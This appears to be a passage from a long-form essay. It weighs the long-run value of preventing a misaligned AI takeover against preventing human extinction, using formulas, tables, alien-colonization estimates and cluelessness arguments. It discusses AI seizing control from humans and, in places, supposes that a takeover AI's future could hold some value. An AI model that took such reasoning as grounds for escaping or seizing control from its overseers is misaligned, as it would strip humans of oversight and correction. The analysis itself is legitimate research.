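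This matters for the comparison with AI, where Forethought finds a common assumption less plausible than it first appears. The assumption is that humans would largely agree after enough thought, while AIs and aliens would reach different conclusions. If the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something stronger would have to do so, such as the force of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and that might also lead AIs to it.

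A takeover loses the most in exactly the case Forethought doubts, as these illustrative values show:

| Who would come to agree | Human-guided future | AI-run future | Loss from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Humans, but not AIs or aliens | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Many humans, AIs and aliens | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The 0.3 is probably too high for an AI that has taken over, because seizing power is evidence of bad values. But the table shows that optimism about moral agreement isn't always a reason to worry more about takeover.

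### What trade could achieve

People don't all have to agree if they can trade, since altruists could buy distant galaxies cheaply from people who mainly want things closer to home. Compromise can help even when both sides care about the same thing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a dispute between people who want to end the suffering of wild animals and people who want to preserve nature. If each side has a 50% chance of complete victory, worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, each expects 50. They might instead agree to remove the animals that the preservationists care about least and keep some of every species. If each side thinks this is 60% as good as victory, each gets 60 instead of an expected 50.

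Trade works much less well between people whose wants have no limit. Someone who wants as many temples as possible to one god has little to offer someone who wants the same for another god. The outcome therefore depends on what share of the people with unlimited wants are trying to do good. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are ten times as common in this group as in the whole population. If altruists were 1% of the population, they would be 10% of this group, and might end up with about 10% of the galaxies.

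Altruists would get much less if a few people held all the power, since those few might include no altruists. A majority could also ban what an altruistic minority valued most. Before considering these arguments, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future at under 1% of its potential. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of them, and settled on 5% to 10% after studying them further.

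Dividing up the galaxies also undermines the idea that the future must be either superb or nearly worthless. If one group uses its galaxies extremely well and the others waste theirs, the total value could fall anywhere in between, depending on that group's share of the galaxies.

### Securing the future or improving it

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests it with a choice about whether to form a world government. The government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours forming the government, even though a future otherwise worth 100 would have an expected value of 95 with it and 99 without it.

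MacAskill argues that there may be far more to gain from improving the future than from preventing catastrophe. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and takeover, and would then achieve 10% of the value that is possible. The future's expected value is 8% of the maximum. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the maximum would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

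This calculation assigns no value to the future after a takeover, but that hardly affects the result. If every catastrophe were a takeover by an AI whose future was worth 8% as much as the human one, removing the risk would gain 1.84 points instead of 2.

A more serious difficulty is that a large gap may not be easy to close. Engineers can test whether an AI obeys instructions, but nobody can do the same for whether a constitution will lead to better galaxies in a billion years. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar importance. They also overlap, because humans can't improve the future after losing control of it.

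### The value of being able to change course

MacAskill hopes for what he calls viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He doesn't think anyone should choose an ideal future now. In viatopia, different moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions slowly and keep many possibilities open. On this view, averting takeover is valuable partly because humans could later discover and correct their mistakes.

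The value of such a choice depends on who makes it. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz estimate the value of future people being able to decide against colonizing space. In their model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and this option adds only 0.07. If the range follows a bell curve, people who avoided every bad future would add about 0.22, so the option in the model provides roughly a third of the possible benefit.

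The people most likely to create a terrible future by colonizing space are also the least likely to decide against colonizing it. They might be selfish or cruel, or too badly organized to stop one group from launching probes. People good enough to give up colonization for moral reasons would probably have created a fairly good future if they had gone ahead.

That makes the option a weak argument for preventing extinction but a somewhat better one for preventing takeover. In some human-guided futures, people would notice a terrible mistake and care about it. An AI indifferent to suffering could understand that its workers were miserable and still have no reason to change anything.

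### If preventing suffering comes first

Everything so far assumes that happiness can make up for suffering. People with suffering-focused views think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and some think no amount of happiness could justify the worst suffering. Many people would refuse a week of the worst possible torture, whatever pleasures they could have afterwards.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, defends these views by pointing to an implication of total utilitarianism. It ranks a world of extremely happy people who never suffer below a world where a much larger number of people live in agony, if the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. But strict suffering-focused views also have an uncomfortable implication, since they can favour an empty universe over billions of flourishing galaxies if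 one person in those galaxies suffers terribly.

Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that human colonization of space would cause more suffering than it prevents. He counts only suffering, so this could be true even if the future had a million happy people for every miserable one. Life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of their stars' light. A civilization that used all of it could run vastly more minds, and even if few of them suffered, there could be much more suffering than before. Scientists might simulate the evolution of animals, military planners might simulate battles in great detail, and useful programs might contain something like pain.

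He then compares humans with aliens who would colonize the same region. Suppose aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and humans who kept control would cause 0.5, but there is a 50% chance that a rogue AI or ruthless competition takes over Earth's expansion and also causes 1 unit. Expansion from Earth then causes 0.75 units on average, so it is better than leaving space to others only if the chance that aliens would come is above 75%.

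If we use the recovered share in place of that chance, the estimates based on Finnveden and Cook lead to opposite conclusions. At 64%, aliens would cause 0.64 units, and extinction would mean slightly less suffering than expansion from Earth, while at 84% it would mean slightly more.

The same assumptions make averting takeover look clearly good, because Earth's civilization expands either way and human control halves the suffering. But Tomasik isn't sure that a rogue AI would be worse than humans. A paperclip maximizer would still need scientists and factory robots, which might be able to suffer, and it might experiment on other creatures. Other AIs might cause less suffering than humans would, particularly those with a goal of minimizing something, such as cancer. Humans would also tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to be able to suffer than whatever an alien would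 simulate. DiGiovanni thinks, very tentatively, that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans.

### The argument between Brauner and Grosse-Holz and DiGiovanni

When Brauner and Grosse-Holz project today's world into space, whether the result is positive or negative depends on how they weight each creature's welfare. It is positive if they weight welfare by number of neurons. If they use the square root of that number, small animals count for much more, and the suffering of wild animals makes the result negative.

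They rely more on a general argument about what future people will want. Future people might want what we would want after careful thought, or things we don't care about, but they are much less likely to want exactly what we would most like to prevent. Far more resources will therefore probably go into deliberately creating good lives than bad ones.

This argument covers what people do on purpose, but suffering is often a side effect. Farmers who keep animals in terrible conditions don't do it to make them suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that future people might create huge numbers of digital workers without caring how they feel. They answer that even a little concern could outweigh this suffering, because minds designed to be happy would contain much more happiness than ordinary workers would contain misery.

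DiGiovanni replies that suffering is easier to produce than anything we value. Intense pain is enough to make a life terrible, but a good life may need freedom, friendship and meaning as well as pleasure. A civilization indifferent to both could therefore produce a lot of suffering and hardly anything good. He also expects the people keenest to spread life to end up controlling most of space. He notes that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come.

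Brauner and Grosse-Holz also suggest that humans might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe, and that this could outweigh the suffering humans cause. Their estimate assumes that future people will spend 40 times as much on goals we would endorse as on opposite goals. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be 10 at most, and that change alone makes their estimate negative. Nobody has any real evidence for either number, so the estimate does little to resolve the disagreement.

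Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue more convincingly that someone who thinks humans would use space badly should usually expect aliens to use it even worse, since aliens would share fewer of our values. This gives pessimists more reason to keep humanity alive. But aliens would settle only part of the space humanity would have used, so they would have to use it enough worse to outweigh the part left empty.

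No such adjustment is needed for a misaligned AI that expands as far as humans would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that preventing extinction by AI is probably good even from the perspective of the people most sceptical about preventing extinction in general. DiGiovanni's tentative view that AI would cause slightly less suffering therefore matters much more here than his doubts about the value of human survival.

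### How values close to ours could be worse than indifference

Soares's point that shared values make both better and worse outcomes possible applies most to humans. A cruel person with permanent power, for example, could do more harm than a galaxy of machines making paperclips.

Compassion can also make people vulnerable to threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. The same threat wouldn't work on a paperclip maximizer. An enemy would have to threaten its paperclips, and destroying those wouldn't hurt anybody. Forethought worries that carrying out even a few threats could ruin a future in which many groups bargain, because suffering may take fewer resources to create than an equal amount of happiness.

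As humans expand into space, they might also enslave aliens, be enslaved by them, or fight one another over territory. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres's warnings about settling space, accepts that planners should take the risk of vast suffering seriously. But it rejects Torres's "Hobbesian picture" as largely flawed and warns that too much scepticism could prevent humanity from flourishing. Defenders have an advantage in conflicts between galaxies, which supports the reply on the risk of conquest but does little to protect minds from a cruel ruler within their own civilization.

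The danger is greatest for people who think that goodness has a low upper limit and badness has no limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a version of this view in which a common-sense utopia is already close to as good as a future can be. With about 10²² reachable star systems, the worst possible future would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good, so even a minuscule chance of the worst would make human survival bad in expectation. The paper presents this as a problem for the view, and few people would accept the conclusion. On this view, the value of averting takeover would depend on whether humans or AIs are more likely to create the worst future.

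### Compassion, bargaining and moral uncertainty

Humans might cause less suffering than today's farms suggest. People support factory farming because they want cheap meat, and most would probably choose an equally cheap substitute that didn't hurt animals. A rich civilization might be able to redesign its digital workers to do the same jobs without pain. People who cared only slightly about suffering might pay 1% more for this, but an AI that didn't care at all would not.

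People who care intensely about suffering could also bargain with everyone else. Tomasik thinks they should let others settle space in exchange for strong safeguards, because they have little chance of preventing colonization and a much better chance of making it more humane. Neither he nor DiGiovanni thinks they should try to bring about extinction. DiGiovanni warns that trying to do so would discredit their cause and might lead to other catastrophes. A takeover might prevent this kind of bargaining by leaving nobody who both cares about suffering and has something to offer.

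Moral uncertainty limits how far anyone should go in either direction. MacAskill estimates in draft work that someone unsure which moral view is right should give suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. Even if this weighting turned a good human future into a bad one, averting takeover could still be good, because the AI's future would contain suffering too.

For example, suppose a human-guided future contains 1 unit of happiness and 0.05 units of suffering, while an AI-run future contains 0.1 units of happiness and 0.02 units of suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, the human-guided future is worth 0.95 and the AI-run one 0.08. If suffering counts ten times as much, they are worth 0.5 and −0.1. The human-guided future has negative value when suffering counts more than 20 times as much as happiness, but takeover is preferable only above 30 times. If the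 AI-run future contained 0.05 units of suffering or more, averting takeover would be better however much suffering counted.

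## What does the comparison come to when numbers are put in?

The estimates so far fit into one formula. Let h, m and a be the value per unit of resources that humans, a misaligned AI and aliens would create. Let q be the recovered share, which the first formulas called s, and let s now be the chance that an AI that takes over goes on to expand. If T is the value of averting a takeover and E is the value of averting an extinction that leaves no successor, both per unit of the resources humanity would have claimed, then

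T = h − [s × m + (1 − s) × q × a]

E = h − q × a

The term in brackets is the value of what follows a takeover. An AI that expands creates value *m* from each unit. If the AI stays at home or destroys itself, aliens eventually recover a share *q* of the units and create value *a* from each, just as they would after a pandemic.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that humans and an expanding AI would reach the same region. That seems about right for an AI that wants distant galaxies, since even a million-year difference in when probes set out would hardly change how far they could get. An impatient AI might stop much sooner. If it settled only a tenth of the region and left the rest to aliens, T would be the same as if s were a tenth as large.

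The formula also assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the galaxies, and that humans who stay in control expand. If humans might decide not to expand, h has to be an average that includes that possibility.

m has to be averaged over only the AIs that expand, because they may differ from those that don't. Suppose half of takeover AIs expand and create no value, while the other half would create 0.5 per unit but never leave Earth. The average over all of them is 0.25, but m should be zero, because only the AIs that create no value reach other galaxies.

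T and E are each the value of averting one catastrophe for certain, so they don't depend on how likely that catastrophe is or how hard it is to prevent.

### The three-to-one estimate

The forum question *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance* includes a simple extreme case in which there is one civilization for every hundred galaxies, and each can reach its neighbours' galaxies as well as its own. If a pandemic killed everyone on Earth, a neighbour could take over humanity's hundred galaxies. A rogue AI would keep all hundred and turn them into something like paperclips. If the neighbours are as good as humans and the AI's civilization is worthless, then h, a, q and s are all 1 and m is 0, so averting extinction is worth nothing in the long run and averting takeover is worth 1.

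Finnveden replied with a less extreme version that used the 70% figure from his simulation as the recovered share. For someone who values aliens as much as humans, and an AI-run universe the same as an empty one, E is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and T is still 1. He concluded that preventing the takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction. He added that the ratio would be lower if aliens were worse than humans or the AI created something good, and higher if the AI did more harm than good. The table gives the ratio for such cases, with h at 1 throughout.

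| Case | m | a | q | s | T | E | T / E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else ever uses the galaxies | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finnveden's comparison | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| The AI has only a 50% chance of expanding | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| The AI does half as well as humans | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| The AI does as much harm as humans would do good | −1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
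| Aliens do 38% as well as humans | 0 | 0.38 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| Best guesses from the evidence so far | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.2 |

The three-to-one ratio depends mostly on the assumption that aliens are as good as humans. Lowering a to 0.38 alone reduces the ratio to 1.4. With the best guesses in the last row, a takeover is only about a sixth worse than an extinction that leaves no successor, and both lose most of the value of a human-guided future.

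Subtracting E from T shows what decides which is worse:

T − E = s × (q × a − m)

A takeover is worse than extinction if aliens would create more value from humanity's share than the AI would, counting the part aliens never reach as zero. The chance that the AI expands affects how much worse one outcome is, but not which one is worse. On the best guesses, aliens would create about 0.24 (0.64 × 0.38) and the AI 0.08.

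Takeover would be slightly better than extinction if the AI were worth 0.25, Christiano's guess for misaligned AIs in general. A causal decision theorist who gives equal weight to self-sampling and self-indication would also find takeover slightly better, because a civilization with a little value is better than almost certain emptiness. They expect aliens to recover only about 3% of humanity's share, so q × a is 0.01, T is 0.93 and E is 0.99.

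### When the signs flip

Averting extinction does harm in the long run if q × a is greater than h. If humans and aliens both do more good than harm, this can only happen if aliens are better than humans, since q can't be more than 1. Aliens would have to be at least 1.56 times as good if they recover 64% of humanity's share, or 1.19 times as good if they recover 84%.

Averting takeover does harm if the whole bracketed expression is greater than h. If the AI is certain to expand, this happens only if the AI is better than humans. With an 80% chance of expansion and the best guesses for aliens, m would have to be above 1.19.

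If the AI is worth 0.08, aliens alone could make averting takeover harmful only if a were more than 7.3, meaning that aliens were over seven times as good as humans. The threshold for extinction is 1.56. The takeover threshold is higher because the AI usually keeps aliens out, so only a fifth of q × a is subtracted from the value of averting takeover, rather than all of it as with extinction. Even if aliens recovered everything and used it exactly as well as humans, T would still be 0.74, while E would be zero.

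E and T can also have opposite signs for people who expect humans to do more harm than good. Suppose h and a are both −1 and m is −1.5. With the same figures for recovery and expansion, E is −0.36, because aliens would leave part of the region empty. But T is 0.33, because human control would usually replace something worse. With the other values unchanged, averting takeover is good if the AI is more than about 9% worse than humans.

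### Surviving a pandemic and then losing control

The formula for E compares extinction with a future that humans guide. People who survive a pandemic may still lose control to AI afterwards. If the chance of that is t, preventing the pandemic is worth

E − t × T

With the best guesses, this is 0.67 if the later chance of takeover is 10%, 0.31 if it is 50%, and negative if it is above 85%. With the inputs behind the three-to-one estimate, where aliens recover 70% of humanity's share and are as good as humans, preventing extinction does long-run harm if the later chance of takeover is above 30%. For someone who is pessimistic about AI and optimistic about aliens, humanity's survival mainly gives a misaligned AI a chance to take galaxies that aliens would have used well.

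That conclusion depends on aliens being better than humans at keeping control of their own AI. If they lost control as often as humans did, and what followed was equally worthless, a would fall to 1 − t. Humanity's survival would then be worth (1 − t) × 0.3, which is positive unless takeover is certain. The best guess of 0.38 for aliens is already based on misaligned AIs controlling 35% of alien resources, so combining it with a very high chance of takeover on Earth would be inconsistent unless there is some reason to think humans are unusually bad at alignment.

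### Giving weight to what aliens want

Some people would raise *a* even if alien values were very different from ours, because of evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that agents should help distant agents with other values if choosing to do so is evidence that those agents will help them in return. In a universe with enough decision-makers whose choices are correlated, a person might then treat what aliens want as partly their own concern.

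Discussing the value of preventing extinction in *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden writes that he would be surprised if this justified giving random alien values more than half as much weight as one's own. If he is right, a is at most 0.5, so E is at least 0.5 even if aliens are certain to take everything humanity leaves.

He also considers the case where alien values get full weight. On his old estimate, aliens would never reach about a third of the space humanity would get to first. If there is also a one-in-three chance that intelligence fails to evolve again on Earth, about a ninth of the space would stay empty on average, which he rounds to 10%. A commenter quoted in *The x-risk model in particular seems to make bake-in quite conservative assumptions* also reaches 10%, by putting the chance that intelligent life doesn't re-evolve at 20% and halving it to allow for aliens. Both figures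 depend on re-evolution being likely, and the speed of human evolution is only weak evidence that it is.

If q is 0.9 and the new civilizations are as good as ours, E falls to 0.1 and the three-to-one ratio becomes ten to one. At the symposium Tremlett organized, MacAskill suggested to Riché that aliens could reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. Riché agreed, but said the reduction could be larger if another civilization would quickly appear on Earth, or if life were common around red dwarfs.

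In the formula for T, q should usually cover only aliens, because an AI that stayed on Earth could still stop a new species from replacing it. If q is 0.9 for extinction and 0.64 for takeover, the best guesses for everything else give an E of 0.66 and a T of 0.89. This assumes the new species is as good as an average alien civilization. A species descended from other apes might well be better, which would lower E further.

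Cooperating with distant agents could also reduce the value of averting takeover, because some of those agents might be misaligned AIs. Finnveden considers this more speculative, since human choices are probably weaker evidence about the choices of minds so unlike ours. If cooperation raised a from 0.38 to 0.5 and m from 0.08 to 0.2, E would fall to 0.68 and T to 0.78, leaving their ratio almost unchanged.

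### Riché's four kinds of work

In 2025 Riché built a model to estimate how aliens change the value of different ways to reduce risk. It combines the saturation and similarity hypotheses from *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* into the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, little value is lost if Earth never produces an expanding civilization, because other civilizations would claim most of the same resources and use them about as well.

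He measures how far this is true with a ratio, n:

n = value if Earth produces no expanding civilization / value if it does

He multiplies a recovered share of 84% by an alien value of 90% to get an n of about 0.75, where 0 means that aliens replace nothing and 1 means that it makes no difference whether Earth's civilization expands.

In the model, an expanding civilization from Earth creates a value of 1 if its AI is aligned and 0 if it isn't. Let p be the chance that Earth produces an expanding civilization, and g the chance that such a civilization is aligned. If Earth doesn't produce one, aliens create C, which Riché sets at n × g. The expected value of the future is

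U = p × g + (1 − p) × C

Riché then compares four idealized kinds of work. The first prevents extinction from nuclear war and bioweapons, which raises p without changing g. The second, which he calls "Plan B", makes a misaligned AI less likely to expand. The third raises g without changing p, so that whatever expands from Earth is more likely to be aligned. The fourth splits its effort equally between raising p and raising g, which is how Riché interprets most AI safety work today.

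For a given change in probability, preventing extinction is worth g − C, because the survivors' civilization may be misaligned too. Plan B is worth C, since it gives aliens the galaxies that a worthless AI would otherwise hold. Raising g is worth 1, the difference in value between an aligned civilization and a misaligned one. Splitting the effort is worth the average of the values for raising p and g.

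Riché also adjusts for difficulty by assuming that multiplying any odds by the same factor is equally hard. The effort that raises a 50% chance to 51% would then raise a 1% chance only to about 1.04%. In practice, he multiplies each value by x × (1 − x), where x is the probability to be changed.

His optimistic case has a 50% chance of alignment and his pessimistic case a 1% chance. In both, aligned AI always expands and misaligned AI expands half the time. So p is 0.75 and g is 0.67 in the optimistic case, while p is 0.505 and g is 0.02 in the pessimistic case.

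| Kind of work | Optimistic, n = 0 | Optimistic, n = 0.75 | Pessimistic, n = 0 | Pessimistic, n = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction from nuclear war and bioweapons | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Make a misaligned AI less likely to expand | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Make an expanding civilization more likely to be aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Split effort between expansion and alignment | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

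Raising n from 0 to 0.75 removes three quarters of the value of preventing extinction. Work on what happens after alignment fails goes from worthless to about half as valuable as the best option, at least in the optimistic case. The value of making an expanding civilization aligned does not change, because aliens get nothing whether the AI is aligned or not.

That last kind of work is not quite the same as averting a takeover. It holds the chance of expansion fixed, so it only replaces misaligned AIs that would have expanded. Some takeovers would leave the galaxies to aliens, and averting one of them gains less. In Riché's optimistic case, aliens are worth 0.5 and a misaligned AI is worth zero, so averting an average takeover is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 rather than 1, before the adjustment for difficulty.

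### How far to trust the model

Riché sets the value of misaligned AI at zero as a compromise between people who think it would be positive and people who think it would be negative. He still argues that releasing a misaligned AI is strongly negative, because it would take galaxies from aliens who might have created something of value.

Giving misaligned AI a small positive value reverses one of the results. If misaligned AI is worth 0.08, a civilization from Earth in the pessimistic case is worth about 0.098 on average. With n at 0.75, aliens are then worth 0.074, slightly less than the AI they would replace, so stopping the AI from expanding would do a little harm. In the optimistic case the same change hardly matters, because aliens would still be worth over six times as much as the AI.

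The model also ties the success of aliens to ours, and this has a larger effect than anything else in the pessimistic case. When the chance of alignment on Earth falls from 50% to 1%, the value of aliens falls from 0.5 to 0.015. That would make sense if the low chance reflected how hard alignment is for everyone. But if people expect humans to fail because of something specific to Earth, such as careless companies or rival governments, there is less reason to expect aliens to fail too.

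If humans had a 1% chance of aligning AI while aliens still had a 50% chance, preventing extinction would be worth −0.12 after the adjustment for difficulty. Making a misaligned AI less likely to expand would be worth 0.12, over six times as much as alignment work. Riché allows for this possibility, saying that people who think humanity is especially bad at alignment might put n above 0.75, or even above 1. The pessimistic columns of the table therefore apply only to people who are equally pessimistic about aliens.

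Riché's 90% for similarity is a guess, though he chose it to be cautious. He gives a 50% chance that aliens do between 90% and 105% as well as Earth's civilization, and an 80% chance that they do between 25% and 200% as well. Multiplying the wider range by 0.84 gives an n between 0.21 and 1.68. The value of preventing extinction in the optimistic case could then be from 0.10 to about −0.08, so his own estimates leave open whether it is positive or negative.

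He expects such similarity partly because of his idea of impartiality. In the discussion of *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, he argues that someone who values a thing only because humans value it should, to be impartial, also value what aliens value. That makes *a* close to *h* almost by definition. People who care impartially about everyone's happiness needn't accept this argument, since they can want humans and aliens alike to be happy without endorsing whatever each species wants.

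If aliens are worth 0.38 and misaligned AI 0.08, the average expanding civilization from Earth is worth 0.69 in the optimistic case, and aliens are worth 55% as much. With Riché's estimate of 84% for recovery, n is about 0.46. Aliens would then reduce the value of preventing extinction by roughly half, instead of three quarters.

The model leaves out the dangers that its first kind of work is meant to prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It assumes that aligned AI always expands, so Earth's civilization fails to expand only if AI is misaligned and doesn't spread. The 25% chance of no expansion in the optimistic case therefore comes entirely from misaligned AI. At Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth, including AI, goes extinct this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return for such an extinction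 at 1–5%. If pandemics and nuclear war had a 2% chance of stopping expansion, the adjustment for difficulty would make preventing them only about a tenth as valuable as the table suggests, with or without aliens.

Riché also seems to make a mistake in combining his adjustments. He first rescales the values to measure the effect of the same change in overall probability, which is fair if equal changes in probability are equally hard. He keeps this rescaling when he instead assumes that equal changes in odds are equally hard, although the second assumption should replace the first. Without the rescaling, in the optimistic case with n at 0.75, Plan B is worth 0.06 and making an expanding civilization aligned is worth 0.17. The order of the four kinds of work stays the same, but Plan B falls to about a third of the value of the best option.

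### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one best guess at a time, over ranges that are reasonable given the earlier evidence. The low figure for q comes from causal decision theory with equal weight on the two rules about observers, and the high figure comes from Riché's reading of Cook.

| Input changed | Range | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of misaligned AI, m | 0.03 to 0.2 | 0.93 to 0.79 | 0.76 |
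| Value of aliens, a | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.91 to 0.86 | 0.87 to 0.62 |
| Recovered share, q | 0.03 to 0.84 | 0.93 to 0.87 | 0.99 to 0.68 |
| Chance that the AI expands, s | 0.5 to 1 | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.76 |

The value of misaligned AI, m, affects T most, but T is still nearly 0.8 when m is 0.2. If every input were set to the value in its range that lowers T most, averting a takeover would still be worth 0.65. Different positions on anthropics and decision theory can move the recovered share from almost nothing to 84%, but they change T by only 0.06.

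For extinction, the recovered share (q) and the value of aliens (a) matter about equally, because they appear in E only as a product, so halving either has the same effect.

The range for m in the table leaves out the worst futures. If there were a substantial chance that the AI would fill space with suffering, T could easily exceed 1. An m of −0.5 gives a T of 1.35, and an m of −1 gives a T of 1.75. No plausible change to q, a or s has an effect that large.

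But h, which is fixed at 1 in both tables, has the greatest effect of any input. If a human-guided future would achieve half of what is possible, and the other civilizations are still worth the same fractions of that future, averting a takeover gains 44% of the best feasible value. If a human-guided future would achieve only 5%, the low end of MacAskill's estimate, the gain is about 4%. Changing m from 0.03 to 0.2 has little effect by comparison.

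The human civilization might also lose value while the others kept theirs. If m stayed at 0.08 and a at 0.38 on the original scale, averting a takeover would remain good until h fell below 0.11, and averting extinction would remain good until h fell below 0.24. A human future would have to be far worse than the one assumed here for a takeover to be preferable, but it could still be better than an empty universe.

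## Can the sign of averting takeover be known at all?

On the best guesses so far, averting a takeover preserves 0.89 of the value of a human-guided future, and no reasonable change to the figures for AIs and aliens makes averting it harmful. But those figures describe civilizations that nobody has seen, and some philosophers think that so little evidence can't justify any particular number. If they are right, we may have no grounds for calling the long-run effects of averting a takeover good, bad or neutral.

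### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that helping an old woman across the road delays you both by a few seconds, and that the two of you then delay many other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child will be born, and everything that child does will be partly a result of your help. Those effects will almost certainly matter more than whether the woman got across.

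We have no reason to expect the effects to cancel out. If each one randomly adds or removes one unit of value, 10,000 effects will typically total around 100 units in one direction or the other. So the chance that helping her turns out for the best is barely above 50%.

Greaves thinks we can live with this, because we should be guided by expected value. For any story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they cancel and leave only the effects we can foresee, a situation called simple cluelessness.

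Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to expect an act to have much better long-run effects than the alternative, other reasons to expect much worse ones, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is giving out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out.

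Averting a takeover involves both simple and complex cluelessness. It might lead to a war in some particular galaxy a billion years from now, but so might allowing the takeover, and we have no reason to think either choice makes that war more likely. Humans might use the galaxies better than AIs because they feel sympathy and might correct their mistakes, but an AI might do better if it lacked human cruelty or cared more about creating good lives. These reasons differ in kind, so judging who would use the galaxies better looks like a case of complex cluelessness.

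*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If this is right, even helping someone across the road would need a better defence than the one Greaves gives.

### Can we assume that a successor would be average?

When Greaves gives the two dictator stories equal probability, she is using the principle of indifference, by which we treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle works well for a coin we know nothing about, but in other cases the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf we have never seen. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of a red cover is 1/2. If they are ten different colours, including red, it is 1/10.

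The same problem affects estimates of an unknown civilization's value. Suppose we know only that aliens would do between 0.001 and 1 times as well as humans. If we spread our probability evenly over that range, the average is about 0.5. If we spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 0.001 to 0.01 is as likely as 0.1 to 1, the average is about 0.14. Both choices look natural, but their averages differ by a factor of more than three.

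Greaves concludes that indifference is safe only in some cases, though nobody knows exactly how to define them. It is safe when comparing two alien civilizations that we know nothing about, since any reason to prefer the first applies equally to the second. It isn't safe when comparing aliens with humans, because we know a lot about humans and judge both by human standards. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché suggests that we treat humanity as typical. This is therefore a reasonable place to start, but we can't use indifference to decide how far the evidence should move us from it.

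Treating a misaligned AI as average is even harder to justify, because an AI that has taken over isn't a random draw from all possible civilizations. We know that its makers trained it on human writing, which suggests it may be better than average, and that it took control from them, which suggests it may be worse.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should have imprecise credences. They would keep every set of probabilities that the evidence allows, rather than a single probability for each possibility. Each set can give an act a different expected value, so an act has a range of them. One act is clearly better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every set.

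For example, take an AI that is certain to expand. Let an empty universe be worth 0 and a very good human-guided future be worth 1. Suppose the evidence allows any expected value from 0.1 to 1 for human control and from −0.2 to 0.8 for the AI. Averting the takeover is then worth between

0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 and 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2

Some permitted probabilities make it very good and others make it very bad, so no verdict follows.

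This differs from the two futures being equally good. If they were, improving the human one by 0.01 would make it the better of the two. Here the same improvement only shifts the range to between −0.69 and 1.21, so we still can't tell which is better.

Greaves considers three accounts of what someone should do in such a case. If an act is permissible unless another beats it on every set of probabilities, averting the takeover and letting it happen are both permissible. If an act is permissible only when nothing beats it on any set, neither is permissible. On the third account, it is indeterminate which of them is permissible. Greaves finds the third account the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. The first two make our problem look much like that of Buridan's ass, the legendary donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay when it could simply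 have picked one.

However, the calculation above reaches −0.7 only if its probabilities are both very pessimistic about humans and very optimistic about AI. That combination may not be reasonable, since obstacles such as the difficulty of building happy minds would hold back humans and AI alike.

Suppose that, whatever the human future is worth, the AI's is worth between −20% and 80% as much. Averting the takeover is then worth between 0.02 and 1.2, which is always positive, even though the ranges for humans and AI are almost as wide as before. The sign is in doubt only if some reasonable view makes the AI's future better than the human one, and wide ranges for the two futures separately don't show that any view does.

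### Mogensen's maximal cluelessness

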